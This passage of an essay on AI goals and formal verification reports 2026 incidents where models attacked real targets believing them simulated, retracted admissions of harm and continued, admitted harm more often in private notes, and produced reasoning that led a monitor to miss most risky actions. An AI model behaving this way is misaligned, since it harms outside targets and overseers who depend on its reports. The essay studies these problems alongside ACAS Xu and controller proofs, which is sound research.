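Notes carried from one stage of a long task to the next can also keep an old label in use. Mythos 5's original summary in the AISI incident called real people "personas", and the model would have read that word again each time it started from the summary. A model that works alone for a day and reads only its own notes has no community to change its usage, unlike Burge's traveller, who has a community that uses "water" for the local liquid.

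### Whether the model's own report could settle it

We can't learn what a model wants simply by asking it, because the robots on Earth and Twin Earth would describe their different goals in the same words.

Burge defends self-knowledge by arguing that a thought about one's own thought inherits that thought's content. This defence still works after a slow switch, because the contents of both thoughts will have changed together. Thinking "I am thinking that water is wet" therefore makes that thought true, whichever liquid it is about.

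In 1989 Boghossian replied with an argument about memory. Suppose that somebody has switched the traveller back and forth for years and now tells them so. The traveller can't say whether last year's thoughts were about water or its twin, but hasn't forgotten anything. Boghossian reasons that if people remember everything they knew, and don't know something now, they didn't know it then. He concludes that the traveller didn't know last year what they were thinking about, even though thinking the thought made it true.

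Burge answers that memory can preserve a thought's content without the thinker having to identify it again, much as "it" in a later sentence refers to whatever an earlier sentence mentioned. Ted Warfield replied in 1992 that the mere possibility of a switch doesn't deprive anyone of knowledge, because we can know something without ruling out far-fetched alternatives. His reply is less reassuring for AI models than for people, because a switch between planets is far-fetched, but developers routinely move models between mock and real environments.

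Burge's guarantee is also narrower than an inspector would need. If a model thinks "I want to finish the exercise", the guarantee implies that it is thinking about the exercise, but not that it wants to finish it. That part of the report could be false for ordinary reasons, and the 2026 investigations give plenty of grounds for doubt:

- Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time when Anthropic asked it normally, and 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.
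- When it had admitted some possibility of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or cut back what it was doing in 7%.
- The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it then continued with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

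Reading the activations added only weak evidence. An interpretability tool that describes activations in words reported a sign that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called it simulated. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up.

An inspector who relies on what a model says can judge it less accurately than one who doesn't. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted having relied so much on what the models said. One of its automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences.

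### How much the incidents can show

Five incidents are a small sample, and all happened in hacking exercises with some safeguards off. People also noticed them because something had gone wrong. UK AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as its four, so such behaviour seems rare overall. It was much more common in AISI's test, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

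The replays provide many more runs, but they take place in simulations, so a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. In 89% of its runs in AISI's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident because it was so often aware of being in a simulation. The replays also begin partway through an attack, so a model may continue partly because it has already started. Both teams also used other models to classify most of the results.

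None of this tests externalism directly. Each replay changed the model's inputs, by adding a line to its summary or altering the output of a command, so its activations changed too. If the inputs were the same and only the surroundings differed, the copies would behave alike apart from random variation, so we could not learn whether they wanted the same thing by counting their attacks.

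## What a formal proof about a network leaves to the verifier

However many times researchers replay an incident, they test only some of the inputs that a model might receive. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the claim:

For every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

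Here x is an input, f(x) is the network's output, P defines a range of inputs and Q is a condition on the output. A program called a *verifier* looks for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. If it shows that there are none, it has proved the claim.

Many networks consist largely of *ReLUs*, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A version of the temperature controller for a heater that can't cool needs only one:

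u = max(0, 0.5(20 − x))

Suppose we want to prove that u stays between 0 and 10 for every x from 0 to 30. If x is at most 20, the rule is a straight line that falls from 10 to 0. If x is above 20, u is 0. The claim holds in both cases, so it holds for every x in the range. But a proof like this for a network with n ReLUs may need as many as 2ⁿ cases.

### Proofs about aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first used a table of advice of more than 2 GB, then found that 45 small networks could replace it in less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

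Each network has 300 ReLUs with two cases each, so checking every combination could mean checking about 10⁹⁰ of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids most of this work. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough.

The algorithm proved, for 42 of the networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These proofs took about eight hours in total. Another property was false, and the counterexample showed a case where a network's output differed from the original table. The algorithm ran out of time on one property.

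These proofs are about the numbers that go into and come out of the network. The interface, not the network, determines that the first input is the distance to an intruder. One proved property is that the network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. If an installer reverses the sign of both angles, an intruder on the right produces the numbers for one on the left. The theorem is still true, but the aircraft now turns towards the intruder.

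Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between real-world quantities and a network's input numbers the *embedding gap*. It also causes ordinary mistakes. If an input should be 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier usually considers every number from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a language in which engineers can write a requirement in metres and state how the software converts metres into input numbers. The proof then covers the conversion, but it still assumes that the number labelled as metres comes from a device that measures metres.

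### Whether the aircraft collide

Even with the sensors connected correctly, good advice at each moment might not keep two aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues left this question for later work. To answer it, a verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, supplied one. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice instantly. They defined a collision as the two coming within 500 feet of each other at the same height. Their program worked backwards from possible collisions and usually took less than a minute to find one that the original networks would allow. In one case the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

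They did prove safety for a modified system that rounds off positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, provided that the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed it. In encounters where the difference in height was changing, fewer than one in ten attempts found a collision, even though each attempt ran 1.5 million simulations.

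So the same networks satisfied the proved properties and still allowed collisions. Both were possible because the properties concerned a single output, while the collisions came from a long series of outputs, each of which changed the next input.

### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did most of the work on the verifier that came second, over two months. In 2017, one of the properties of the aircraft networks took more than two hours per network on average, and the competition now allows about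 two minutes per problem for those networks.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the verifier checks whether small changes to a picture can change its answer. Two transformers, the type of network also used in language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each. In one set of language problems, a separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorts the results into two classes. The verifier checks that this small network gives the same answer for every point in a box around several rephrasings of a sentence. Whether a new rephrasing falls inside the box depends on the first model, which the proof doesn't cover.

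The network that a verifier checks also differs from the one that people run. Computers round their results, so a + (b + c) can differ slightly from (a + b) + c, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software. Two copies of the same file may therefore compute slightly different numbers from the same input. Cordeiro and colleagues describe networks with hidden faults that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. To settle disputes about counterexamples, the organisers of the 2026 competition fixed the exact version of the software, and they accept that the verdict in borderline cases depends on that choice. Anyone who wants exact duplicates has to specify the rounding and the order of additions as well as the weights.

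It will probably become possible to prove properties of larger networks as AI systems get better at proofs. Deriving conclusions from premises would then take less work, but somebody would still have to check that the premises are true.

### When the room reaches 20 °C

The temperature controller is simple enough to show which premises a proof needs. Its rule is u = 0.5(20 − x). If the environment adds k times u to the reading at each step, the next reading is x + 0.5k(20 − x). Subtracting 20 leaves (1 − 0.5k)(x − 20), so each step multiplies the distance from 20 by 1 − 0.5k, as before. The distance shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when this factor is between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0 and 4.

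| k | Factor | Readings from a start of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25 |
| 4 | −1 | 10, 30, 10, 30 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 10, 35, −2.5, 53.75 |

Because k depends on the heater, the room and the wiring, and is not in the controller, nobody could prove from the rule alone that the reading approaches 20. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) recommends making such assumptions explicit, and writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M has the property P given the environment E. Here M is the rule, P is that the reading approaches 20, and E must include the condition on k.

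To prove that the *room* approaches 20 °C, we also need the premise that the thermometer reads in Celsius. The two premises interact. Suppose the heater warms the room by 2.5 °C for each unit of output. With a Celsius thermometer, k is 2.5, the factor is −0.25, and the room settles quickly. With a Fahrenheit thermometer, the same warming raises the reading 1.8 times as much, so k is 4.5, the factor is −1.25, and the temperature swings more widely at every step. With a weaker heater, the room would settle smoothly at 20 °F.

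In a similar problem set from the competition, the task is to check whether a network keeps a small drone stable. The designers supply a quantity along with the network, and the verifier checks that this quantity falls at every step, as the distance from 20 does when k is between 0 and 4. But the drone's motion comes from a second network, trained to imitate the physics. A proof would show that the first network stabilises the second. How well that result applies to a real drone depends on how accurately the second network imitates the physics.

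### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) uses this case to argue that a proof could not have prevented the mistake. Programmers work from a model of the world, and the model they used here left out the moon. They would have written the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, from the same model.

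Smith concludes that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that a program and a specification agree, and suggests calling this "relative consistency". When they disagree, the error may be in the specification. This happened with one of the aircraft properties, which failed for 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that people later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable.

An even simpler specification can go wrong. A program asked to find two numbers whose product is 14 may answer 1 and 14. If we rule out 1, it may answer −1 and −14. Each answer fits the specification but isn't what we wanted. Similarly, a set of problems in the 2026 competition has one network draw a car at a requested distance and another estimate the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree, without involving a real car.

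The controller's proof also assumes that nothing but the heater affects the reading. If the room loses one degree at each step and k is 1, the reading settles at 18, where the heater adds what the room loses. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this room because the assumption fails.

Smith says that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Philosophers' theories of representation would supply part of one, since they try to explain what makes a state about missiles and not about radar echoes. Even a perfect theory of representation would still leave open the other part, whether the model is accurate. The station's signal may well have been about missiles, which is why it was a false alarm when there were none.

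In a related accident, an operator put a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a computer that then happened to come into service, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack. The program had nothing to do with the mistake. The reverse happened in 2026, when models mistook real systems for simulated ones. In both cases, the cause was what the system was connected to.

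Nancy Leveson, a software-safety specialist quoted by egdaylight on a blog, agrees that verification shows only "the consistency of two formal models". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies to a similar argument by James Fetzer. Paulson accepts that all models simplify, but says this is an objection only to the view that proofs can replace testing altogether. That seems right, and Smith also calls a proof "added insurance". The problem is harder when realistic testing is too dangerous, as it would be for a missile system or some uses of advanced AI. Smith points out that simulations can't replace those tests, because they rely on the same models.

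### Modelling a street

Writing down the environment is much harder for a car than for a heater. Suppose a car brakes automatically when a network recognises an obstacle in the camera image. We want to prove that the car always keeps a safe distance, but we don't know how many vehicles and pedestrians will be around it or what they will do. If our model of the environment allows them to do anything, a crash is always possible and the proof fails. If it allows only what people usually do, the proof doesn't cover the unusual cases, which cause many of the crashes. One compromise is to use probabilities where we have good data and assume the worst elsewhere.

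"Pedestrian" is also hard to define mathematically. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by requiring the whole car to keep a minimum distance from any object, then working out what the network has to do to meet that requirement.

We can also start from the system and the property we want, and calculate the weakest assumption about the environment that would guarantee that property. For the controller with a constant k, this assumption is that k lies between 0 and 4. A monitor could then check the assumption while the system runs, by dividing each change in the reading by the output that came before it. If the output was 5 and the reading fell from 10 to 5, k is −1, and the monitor can sound an alarm after a single step.

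The same monitor would not detect that the thermometer reads in Fahrenheit. If the heater warms the room by 1 °C per unit of output, k is then 1.8, which is within the permitted range, so no alarm sounds while the room cools to −6.7 °C. The monitor can only check how the readings respond to the outputs. To check what the readings measure, somebody needs a second thermometer that they already trust.

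### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems. In their plan, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They explain that without a world model, we can prove only how outputs depend on inputs, but we often want to know about outcomes.

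The world model may include its own uncertainty. In one of their examples, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, so a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A long-running agent would therefore need an extremely accurate model, or one whose mistakes rarely matter.

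Critics think the plan fails here. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker objects that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. A comment on the essay replies that we know all the physical laws that matter in everyday life, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones.

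Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong reply to anyone who would rely on testing alone, since testers also assume that deployment will resemble their tests. The reply about physics is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that physical laws don't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on what human cells are like. A verifier also couldn't learn from those laws what a company means by a resolved complaint.

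Some specifications also bring back the problem of content. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. We might prefer a rule that it must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, we need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They also consider specifications that use a second trained network to recognise things that are hard to define, such as people. We then have to work out what that network's states represent before we know what the proof about the first network means.

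### Every possible environment

A verifier could avoid choosing an environment by proving that a property holds in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at the top of their scale of world models, as the one that would give the most safety if it succeeded. They think it may suit some engineering components but not anything that involves society.

Claims about outcomes can't be expected to hold in every environment. "The room approaches 20 °C in every environment" is false, because one possible environment has a broken heater and another has an open furnace next door. For any network, a complete list of environments includes some in which the outcome fails to happen whatever the network does. The properties that can still hold in every environment are those that concern only the network's inputs and outputs, such as "u is positive whenever x is below 20". Richmond's broad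 externalism has a similar limit if its list includes every environment.

We can, however, put the conditions inside the claim. The room approaches 20 °C in every environment where k is constant and between 0 and 4, the thermometer reads in Celsius, and nothing else affects the reading. This is true of the rule wherever anyone installs it, so every copy of the controller has this property. An internalist can reasonably say that this property is what the internals fix. It is also a practical version of Fodor's function from surroundings to outcomes, because a developer could prove it once and publish it with the weights. But customers can't use it to predict what their own copy will do until they have checked the conditions, and different conditions would give an equally true theorem about 20 °F.

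### Agents that change their surroundings

Checking the conditions once is enough only if they stay true. Suppose the controller's heater wears out and loses half its power at each step, so that k is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. These values are all between 0 and 4, but the factors are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and their product approaches about 0.29 instead of 0. A room that starts at 10 °C levels off at about 17.1 °C. To prove that it reaches 20 °C, we need a stronger premise, for example that k always stays between 0.5 and 3. Each step then removes at least a quarter of the remaining distance.

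The controller wears out its heater by accident. A capable agent can change much more, and may do so on purpose. It might install new software, hire people or replace its own sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should *assume* that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. People also adapt to AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety figures from the early years. Similarly, if a model resolves complaints by offering refunds, more customers may start to complain.

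One solution is to prove that the agent never leaves the range of environments the proof covers, by showing that every action it might take from any situation in the range leads to another situation in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for models based on physics, where the specification would require the system to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. This works well for a machine that can do only a few things. For an agent with internet access, the verifier's model would need to cover nearly everything that people and other programs might do in response.

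The proof also assumes that the range was right at the start. Suppose somebody had proved that the models in Anthropic's hacking exercises could not affect outsiders, on the premise that the test network was sealed. The proof could have been valid, but its premise would have been false because the network was misconfigured.

### What to write in a claim about a goal

A developer has to specify at least four things before others can check its claim that a deployed model has a certain goal. The table lists them for the controller and for a model that handles complaints.

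| What to specify | Controller: "its goal is a room at 20 °C" | Model: "its goal is satisfied customers" |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A Celsius thermometer in this room and a heater | Which messages it receives, what it can send or pay out, and who marks a complaint as resolved |
| Range of environments | k stays between 0.5 and 3, and nothing else heats or cools the room | The kinds of customer, product and company policy that the claim covers |
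| Relevant history | An engineer tuned it to bring rooms to 20 °C | What its training rewarded, including any later fine-tuning |
| What would void the claim | A new thermometer, a worn heater or a change to the rule | A new definition of "resolved", new tools, further training or evidence that it misleads customers |

For the controller, the first two entries are enough to prove that a room starting 10 degrees too cold will be within 0.6 degrees of the target after ten steps. For the complaints model, nobody can yet write the second entry precisely enough for a proof, and the network is probably far too large for today's verifiers. The table is still useful there because it shows what testers would need to vary.

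The proof about the room doesn't depend on the controller's history, so a controller formed by chance with the same rule would bring the same room to the same temperature. But proving that a system will reach an outcome doesn't prove that the outcome is its goal. We can prove that a marble in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, and few people would say that it wants to. On a historical theory, the engineer's tuning makes 20 °C the controller's goal, while on a use-based theory the tuning is only evidence of the goal. A developer who leaves out the tuning should therefore say which sense of "goal" the claim uses.

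The last entry matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because each person who downloads them then has to check whether the claim still applies.
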